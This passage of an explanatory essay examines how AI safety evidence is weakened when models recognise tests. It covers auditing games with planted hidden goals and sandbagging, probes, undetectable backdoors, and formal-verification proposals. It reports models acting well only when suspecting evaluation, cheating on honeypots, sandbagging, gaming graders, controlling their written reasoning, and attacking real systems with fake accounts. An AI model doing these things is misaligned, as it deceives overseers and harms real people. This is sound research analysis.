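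The reply is stronger for a single company's product than for the public as a whole. Someone Claude refuses can try Grok for $58, and no developer can patch model weights that people have already downloaded. Patching also doesn't remove answers that attackers already have, which matters more for weapon recipes than for insults.

Patching a jailbreak depends on someone noticing it and reporting it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find jailbreaks still lack a safe and reliable way to tell the companies, and they want the AI industry to adopt a disclosure system like the one cybersecurity built decades ago. An attacker who finds a jailbreak and means to use it has good reason to keep quiet, so the developer's record will still show no successful attack.

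## Tests for hidden goals when the model may recognise the test

In most of the earlier cases, the system behaved the same whether or not it was being tested. SIKE had the same weakness whether an academic or a spy attacked it, and CompCert translated Csmith's test programs the same way it translated any others. A language model, however, can infer that it is being tested, for example because the company described in its instructions doesn't seem to exist. If it behaves well for that reason, its good behaviour is evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

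Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a fairly harmless example. BrowseComp measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, so those runs were a poor measure of how well it could search.

The problem is worse for alignment properties, because a model with a hidden goal, meaning an aim it pursues but conceals, is the kind that would gain most from recognising the test.

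### Clean tests from a suspicious model

Suppose that a model with a hidden goal suspects a test with probability s. Whenever it suspects one, it behaves well. Otherwise it misbehaves with probability p. Its chance of misbehaving in any one test is then (1 − s)p. If a safe model always behaves well, the likelihood ratio after n clean tests is

(1 − (1 − s)p)ⁿ.

As s approaches 1, (1 − s)p approaches 0 and the ratio approaches 1 for any n. If the model is certain to suspect every test, even a million clean results do not change the odds.

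This formula is optimistic, because it treats suspicion as a fresh coin flip in each test. Testers tend to write their scenarios in the same style and run them with the same software, so a model that sees through one scenario will probably see through others. In the extreme case it recognises either all the tests or none of them, and the ratio becomes

s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ.

No number of tests can bring this below s. The table gives both ratios for 500 clean tests of a model that misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not recognise the test.

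| Chance that the model suspects a test | Ratio if it judges each test separately | Ratio if it recognises all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 50% | practically 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.007 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.999 |

Real models presumably fall somewhere between the two columns. The difference between the columns matters at 90%, where 500 tests are either very strong evidence or nearly worthless. In the first case, a tester can make up for the model's ability to recognise tests by running more of them, but in the second, only tests that look more like real use will help.

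### Less misconduct or more suspicion

The same formula shows why a falling rate of misconduct is hard to interpret. If a developer retrains a model and its measured rate drops from 10% to 1%, the model may now misbehave a tenth as often, or it may misbehave as readily as before but now recognise nine tests in ten.

OpenAI and Apollo Research ran into this problem in September 2025 when they trained OpenAI's models against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. After training, the models took such actions much less often in tests, but they also reasoned more often about being tested. Further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

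To separate the two explanations, a tester has to change only the model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 that did this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model was put in a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that it isn't supposed to take. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

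Without the added line, ten clean runs would be good evidence against the model being one that cheats 34% of the time, because such a model is only about 0.016 times as likely to produce them as a model that never cheats. Adding the line cut cheating by about four fifths, which raises that likelihood ratio to 0.48 and makes ten clean runs much weaker evidence.

The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice, who later dropped a more dramatic title, calls it very tentative. The experiment used one environment, chosen because the same change had been the most revealing in earlier work. The added line may have done more than raise suspicion, because a model told that somebody is measuring its behaviour could reasonably infer that shortcuts are unwelcome.

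Other results in the same post suggest that suspicion was at least part of it, though. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate of the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws and was not designed as a trap. Overall it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. Some of the cheating was also easy to miss. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had flagged, they looked like false alarms, because the model had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from those in its code.

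Developers can also alter a model's suspicion that it is being tested by changing its internal activity. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, and deception rose by more than it had in earlier models. This method shows more directly how much good behaviour depends on the model recognising the test, as long as the suppression doesn't damage something else.

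### Measuring suspicion

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model says it may be being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, released with the model in June 2026, reports a significantly higher rate of such remarks than in prior models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Few evaluators do this, though it seems sensible.

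A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues studied six models with publicly available weights. They built probes for each by comparing its internal activity on prompts that claimed to come from a real user with its activity on prompts that claimed to come from an evaluator. They then tried the probes on ordinary chats and questions from an honesty benchmark. Given one chat and one benchmark question, the best probe for each model rated the benchmark question as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet a judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers to the honesty questions. The probe's rating of a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

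The probes may be detecting something simpler than a belief about being tested. Benchmark questions differ from ordinary chats in style and subject, and a probe could rely partly on those differences to tell them apart. But Heidari and colleagues found that pushing the models' internal activity towards the test-like side could make the models mention tests more often, so the activity is somewhat connected to what the models say. They also compared versions of one model family from different stages of training. The distinction was already present before the developers trained the model to act as an assistant, and it became clearer afterwards.

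Anthropic uses internal measurements too. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. For Mythos 5.2, the company reported the share of audit transcripts in which the model treats the situation as a test and this affects a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes this share as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% and 43% figures are not comparable, because noticing a test is easier than acting on it.

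The main complaint in cheema's post is that the system card hardly estimates in which direction, or by how much, awareness of being tested changes behaviour. This omission is serious because a model that suspects a test might take more care, show off or point out that the scenario looks artificial, and only some of these responses make the test misleading. The honeypot experiment with Fable 5.2 provides one such estimate, for one environment. Anthropic nonetheless rates the risk from misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees.

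Suspicion probably isn't spread at random across the tests. If it were, testers could recover the evidence lost to the 43% by running about 75% more tests. In Mythos Preview, the clear cases of voiced awareness came mainly from scenarios that hinted at testing and from the most extreme ones, such as one in which the model was told that a misaligned AI had stolen it. The most important tests, those for the worst behaviour, need extreme scenarios, so they may be the ones the model recognises most readily.

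### Mistaking real people for a simulation

A model can also suspect a test when there isn't one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

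In a fifth case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, as was standard at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

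*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model was just playing along with what it took for a game, by rebuilding the exercise in a real simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar but less striking results.

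Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They are right that this excuse is weak, since nine runs with real victims show that a model can do harm even when it believes nothing is at stake. If a model suspects it is being tested, a clean result can be nearly worthless, but a failed test still needs an explanation.

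Newer models behaved better in such tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and its government testers at AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. OpenAI and Apollo Research had met the same ambiguity a year earlier.

### Searching for planted goals

A test that finds no hidden goal is hard to interpret, so researchers have built positive controls. They plant a goal or habit in a model, train the model not to admit it, and give the model to people or programs that don't know what was planted. In an early auditing game (Marks et al., 2025), teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the planted objective, while a team that could only talk to the model did not. The game used a single model with a single objective, so it gives no useful estimate of the elicitation rate.

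For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many answers. Others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, appear only in certain contexts. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated each target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the results for ordinary conversation and for some of the extra tools.

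| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Also continuations of raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Also messages the target wrote as if it were the user, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Also answers whose opening words the agent chose, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Also transcripts from Petri, a standard auditing program | 30.9% |
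| Also a method of pushing the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Even with the best tool, the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of runs. If a single such audit found nothing, the odds that the model has a hidden behaviour would fall to 0.42 times their previous value at best, so a 50% probability would fall to 30%. With conversation alone, it would fall only to 39%.

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent always had to name ten candidates, so the results don't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. In a real audit, somebody would have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was true. The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. Using conversation alone, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. Auditors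 of a new model don't know which kind of hidden goal they are looking for, so they can't tell whether their audit would be good at finding it.

### A game the auditors lost

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, for instance by failing a test of dangerous skills. A red team at AISI prepared two sandbagging models and three clean ones. The sandbaggers performed badly unless the prompt contained a secret password, which let the red team prove that they still had the hidden ability. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training any of the models.

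The blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It was over 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and it cleared Cedar, which was a sandbagger. It wrote that it was confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taken at face value, these results suggest that a model this team cleared was more likely to be sandbagging than one it flagged, but Taylor and colleagues rightly say that so few models and a single blue team can't give a reliable detection rate.

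The red team had trained Cedar to copy the answers of a much smaller model, so that its mistakes looked like those of a weak model. It had also trained two of the harmless models to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. The third harmless model, Yew, was a small model padded with layers that do nothing, to make it seem large. In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team's methods mostly worked, although the team still missed one sandbagger.

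In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and became less suspicious of one harmless model, but also of Oak, the other sandbagger, and it ended up judging two of the five models correctly. Despite this score, training on a single correct worked answer from the relevant test was enough to restore both sandbaggers' full ability. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, the only test on which Oak underperformed. Some harmless models also improved with training, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

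To find out what a model can do, it is enough to train away any sandbagging before a dangerous-capability test. The developer doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging, and the method doesn't depend on hiding the test from the model. It doesn't carry over to goals, because a tester can show a model the right answer to a chemistry question, but no single answer would show that the model has no hidden aim.

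### Planted goals and goals that arise in training

These detection rates apply to a real model only if planted goals resemble the goals that training might produce by accident. Planted goals may be harder to find, partly because a red team chooses how to disguise them. Taylor and colleagues also point out that their red team trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might catch them. A model that developed its own plan to sandbag might have to think it through.

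Other considerations point the opposite way. Taylor and colleagues warn that training may recover a password-locked model's abilities more easily than those of a model that sandbags because of its own goal, since that model might resist the training. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, but not to hold back the behaviour whenever they suspected an audit. Some of the models flattered the auditor in ordinary conversation. A capable model that had a hidden goal and was good at recognising evaluations would not show the behaviour so readily.

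AuditBench gives the clearest reason for caution, because the success of its audits depended heavily on how each behaviour was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They also used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train models not to confess. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. The tool helped only modestly on models trained on conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when those models had the stronger training against confessing. There is therefore little basis for assuming that audits will work equally well on behaviours that nobody planted.

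Jordan Taylor, who led the sandbagging study, writes in a personal note that auditors can usually find planted goals that a model is aware of, but that today's researchers may be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what is coming.

Tests with planted goals can still show that a method is unreliable. If a method fails to find crude goals that its users planted, nobody should rely on it to find subtle ones. Several methods that evaluators were using failed in this way in the sandbagging game.

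### Looking inside the model and at its training

A model may fake its behaviour in a test, so evidence that is harder for it to control is useful. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, which can answer questions that behaviour leaves open. For example, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Its behaviour alone could not show whether it understood that these actions were wrong, but its internal activity indicated that it did.

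So far these tools have done less well as detectors. In AuditBench, the tools that use the target's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and made little difference on models trained on conversations. In the sandbagging game, probes for deception correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers as deceptive on many tasks, and using them would have somewhat improved the blue team's answers. But the probes also flagged harmless models with odd habits, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. A probe has its own elicitation rate and false alarm rate, and it needs positive controls as much as a test by conversation does.

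Testing also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that someone who trains a classifier can plant some hidden behaviours that no efficient test will detect. In certain cases, this holds even for tests with full access to the classifier's internals.

A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity, and many monitors depend on it. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that monitoring found no sandbagging and no long-running strategic deception. It also reported that the model is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes the clean result weaker evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such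 monitoring possible are weakening.

Records of training and testing are also useful because they cover what a model did on a very large number of occasions, most of which nobody had designed to test its goals. After the four hacking incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training, for signs that a model had reached the internet. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again and no other cases as serious.

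That second finding is a small positive control. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, finding all four known incidents shows with 95% confidence only that the search catches more than 47% of such incidents. Even that bound may be too high, because the four had already turned up in earlier searches and may have been the easy ones to find. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of them because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access.

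Developers also know what they rewarded during training, and can consider whether it was likely to produce a hidden goal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats this as a ground for confidence separate from its tests of behaviour. It concludes only that the training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and it lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This modest wording is appropriate because training records show which answers earned a reward, but a model would earn the same rewards whether it gave good answers because it wanted to be helpful or because it expected a grader.

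## Guaranteed Safe AI: the proposal to prove AI systems safe

If a model can recognise its tests, watching it behave well is weak evidence about its goals. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that the developers of safety-critical AI should instead supply a quantitative guarantee: a proof that the system stays within stated limits, or a proved bound on the probability that it doesn't. The seventeen researchers behind the proposal include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known people in the field. Their scheme has three parts:

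- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where those effects are uncertain, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. The specification should ideally come from public deliberation, because it sets how much risk society accepts.

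The verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, so the AI that produced it can remain a black box. Someone who checks a proof in Lean doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it. Similarly, a model with a hidden goal could do only what passes the check.

### The case against relying on red-teaming

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that red-teamers can miss serious failures, however hard they look. They cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release. Users got around its safeguards within a day. Attackers may also be more skilled than the testers, and a deceptive model might detect features that occur only in tests.

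A clean red-team report is therefore not a guarantee, but it may still have value, depending on the elicitation rate. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. An observer with no prior opinion would put the probability of this at 63%. But they point out that the inference fails if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

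They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative assurance |
| 1–2 | Improvised tests, then standard tests that allow comparison between systems |
| 3 | Tests generated at random from a template |
| 4–5 | An automated search for failures, at level 5 with access to the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
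| 8 | A search with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered so far |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Levels 6 and 7 fall short because a search that would eventually cover everything gives no bound at the time someone has to decide whether to deploy the system.

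Even at level 10, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system meets the specification. With ε at 0.001 and one step per day, this lower bound falls to 69% after a year. The proposal therefore includes monitors that look for signs that the world model is wrong, a backup system that can take over safely, and permission to operate for a limited time.

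### A machine that makes DNA

A DNA synthesiser builds strands of DNA from a sequence of letters that a customer supplies. Dalrymple and colleagues want machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens and, more ambitiously, an AI system that judges the risk of any sequence. The table lists the three parts of the scheme for each goal.

| | Fixed list of pathogens | Any harmful sequence |
|---|---|---|
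| What engineers must model | The machine's software and processor, and every order a customer could send | How any sequence could affect human health |
| What they must specify | The machine never builds a sequence that matches the list | The risk of harmful use stays below a set limit |
| What they must prove | No order can start the machine unless the comparison with the list found no match | Every sequence the system accepts is below the limit in the model |

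The fixed-list version is an ordinary problem in program verification. Engineers could define a match, then use the methods behind CompCert to prove that the comparison finds every match and that no other route through the software starts the machine. The theorem would remain true even if the machine built a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed, or if somebody replaced the verified software. It also covers only this machine, not what customers do with its products.

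The ambitious version would catch unlisted harmful sequences, but it needs a world model that can predict whether a new sequence is harmful, and biologists don't have one.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique centred on this gap. He argued that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could work from. The state of the art was a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. A human body, by contrast, has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its harm.

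Even with complete rules, a prediction would also need data about the starting state. Dickson's example is a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they write that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

Dickson also said that no physical system in use came with a proof of the kind proposed. Engineers had verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, and nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. A buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to find out whether the machine they have matches the one described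 in the proof.

Steve Omohundro, one of the seventeen, replied that engineers don't have to verify whatever systems they happen to find. They can design systems to be easy to verify. They also don't have to simulate everything. A weight on a spring, without friction, has a constant total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. Neither term can be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). One line of algebra limits the weight's position for all time, without predicting where it will be at any moment. This works because the spring conserves energy. Nobody has found a comparable law for viruses in human bodies.

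Omohundro's other example was bridges. Engineers have rules for safe bridges, and a proof checker could confirm that an AI's design follows them. That would be useful, but we are confident that bridges built by these rules stay up because of experience. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood bridges better. A proof that a design follows the rules relies on that record to show that the bridge is safe, much as a security reduction relies on failed attacks.

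Omohundro's strongest reply was that an adversary doesn't draw inputs at random. He agreed that test statistics put an upper bound on the error rate when the inputs in use resemble those in the tests. But if one input in a billion causes a failure, a million random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time, while an attacker needs to find it only once. This is a good argument against random testing of anything that people will attack, but a weaker one against testing with adaptive attacks, which search for the rare input as a real adversary would.

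Some of Dickson's critique addresses a stronger claim than the 2024 proposal makes, since the proposal accepts bounds on probabilities and includes narrow targets such as the fixed list. He seems to be right about the ambitious targets. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But a guarantee has to cover every possible path, not just the one a plan follows.

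### Where the objections leave alignment properties

Omohundro's stated aim was to protect infrastructure such as software, cryptography and hardware from attacks by AI. He did not promise to prove that an AI is aligned. A proof that a power station's controller rejects every unauthorised command holds regardless of the attacker's goals. Such proofs are an alternative to showing that an AI is aligned, and they work where people can specify precisely what the protected system may do.

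Two of Dickson's objections are much weaker against a proof about the AI itself. A neural network is a mathematical object, and its developer has all of its parameters, so the proof doesn't require mapping a brain. The rules for computing an output from an input are also known exactly, apart from details such as rounding.

The hard step is stating the property. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on the world, so the problem of modelling the world returns. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then somebody has to define a belief in terms of the network's parameters and activity, and find a reliable way to read it. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

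A measurable substitute, such as a score from human judges, may track harm well until developers optimise a system for it. The system may then produce harmful outputs that score well. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of the goal. They're largely right, but a tester, unlike a verifier, can recognise a lie in a transcript without a definition of lying.

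### What people have proved about small transformers

Some properties of networks, such as accuracy on a simple task, are easy to state. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to name the largest. It had one layer and represented each input number internally as a list of 32 numbers. The bounds cover average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs, whereas a classifier's certificate covers only inputs close to one picture.

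The simplest proof runs the network on every input. To find shorter ones, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks solve the task. A network gives each number in the input a weight, called attention, that grows about 3.4-fold each time the number goes up by one, so a number gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as one that is ten lower. The network then copies the number with the most attention, which is nearly always the largest.

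The researchers turned this explanation into procedures that calculate a bound from a network's parameters, and proved that the procedures never overestimate the accuracy of any network of this design. One procedure uses the fact that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied inputs built from the same numbers. A faster procedure also replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations and assumes that the resulting errors have the worst possible effect.

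| Proof | Average proved accuracy | Operations | Effect on cost of doubling the range of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 32 times |
| Check the simple inputs | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 8 times |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 4 times |

By the same formulas, adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the computation needed for the exhaustive proof by about 80, but for the second proof by only about 1.6. So understanding a network can greatly reduce the computation needed to prove something about it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also recommends using the method to test explanations, because a wrong account of how a network works tends to give a poor bound.

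For safety, however, the error rate matters more than the accuracy. The networks were wrong on 0.08% of inputs on average, but the second proof shows only that the error rate is at most 4.7%, nearly sixty times as high. The third proof's limit is 30%. With some cruder approximations, the proved accuracy fell to practically zero, although the networks' actual accuracy was unchanged.

Gross and colleagues trace the problem to small errors that accumulate. When they approximated several parts of the network separately, each error was small, but they had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true figure. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. If so, the difficulty will grow with each of the dozens of layers in a large model. One remedy they suggest is to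 estimate what typically happens instead of bounding the worst case.

### Estimates between proof and sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that also funded the work on small transformers, is developing such estimates. Its researchers want to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen in a test.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see one case, but they can estimate the three probabilities with around three million. This reduction depends entirely on independence, which Butler and Finelli refused to assume for redundant software. ARC hopes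 to derive independence from the network's structure instead of assuming it.

ARC calls such estimates mechanistic, a term it has not formally defined. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs somebody tries. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those hundred cases but keeps its estimate for every other input at 0 until somebody supplies a structural reason to change it. This would be unreasonable for most systems, but it is a sensible precaution for a model that may behave differently when it recognises a test. ARC researcher Michael Winer makes this connection to deceptive models in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026).

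Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested early methods for estimating how likely a model is to produce a particular next token when given random text of various kinds. They used language models with one, two and four layers. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about four billion runs. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once.

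One group of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input a thousand times as common as it really is, each success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success. The other group extrapolates from the model's internal activity. The main method in this group splits the activity on each run into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real runs yield more than four billion artificial ones.

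Both groups beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, so it's likely to fail where red-teamers fail. Extrapolation can give a useful estimate when nobody has found such an input, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in it despite its weaker results. Its accuracy depends on the two parts being independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that this difference can bias the estimate.

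A later method, from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), doesn't run the network at all. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the averages of the network's internal values, how those values vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. The paper proves that for sufficiently wide networks with random parameters, and for high enough precision, this takes less computing than sampling for the same average error. The advantage grows in proportion to the network's width.

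One experiment on rare events compared the method with sampling that used similar computing power, enough for 5,695 runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing a probability of zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. The method had a typical error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

Such an estimate is a third kind of evidence. It can give a probability for a failure that has never occurred in a test, which a null result can't do. But unlike a proof, it can be badly wrong about the network in question, because the theorem limits only the average error over many random networks. Wu and Hilton checked the methods against brute-force sampling for events as rare as one in a billion, which serves as a positive control. Researchers can't run this check on events too rare to sample, where the estimates would be most useful.

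Wu and colleagues list trained networks, the kind developers deploy, as an open problem because training gives a network structure that the method doesn't account for. Winer says this kind of analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if somebody scrambled a network's parameters to hide what it does, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training. The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs as good or bad, which Winer calls the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, so ARC's work hasn't brought the specification problem closer to a solution. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, calls the programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

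### Cheaper proofs in 2026

The main public funder of the guaranteed-safe approach, ARIA, has narrowed its aims. ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research, started its Safeguarded AI programme while David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 proposal, worked there. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, the original plan was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. One part of the programme would have paid a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that the approach needs.

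ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) said frontier models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has focused since May 2026 on tools for writing and checking specifications and proofs, and on cybersecurity. Balancing an energy grid and designing clinical trials remain possible demonstrations. The new focus fits the evidence, because Dickson's objections are weakest for software, where the world model can be little more than a list of what an attacker may do.

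ARIA's forecast has held up, at least for mathematical proof. Anthropic's post *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company had published in September. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days. Omohundro had expected such progress, and Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with proving.

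Verification used to take scarce specialists years of work, which was the usual reason for not doing it. That obstacle is disappearing for software with a clear specification. Translating old programs into a safer language, another of the 2024 examples, looks much more practical if AI agents can also prove that the new program does the same thing as the old one.

Making proofs easier to produce helps less with neural networks. An AI prover may discover arguments too long or strange for people to find, including reasons why small errors cancel. But even a better prover can't find a short proof of a good bound if none exists.

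It also doesn't tell anyone what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have agreed on that statement for centuries, so a prover knows what to prove and a reader can quickly check whether a proof is about the right thing. "This model does not deceive its developers" has no such formal version. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. People would still have to decide which answer they want in each case, and be careful about taking advice from the system whose behaviour the specification is meant to limit.

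## A safety case built on a theorem about debate

Debate is a training method that relies on human judgement instead of a formal definition of honesty. Two AI systems argue about a question before a less capable judge, who picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

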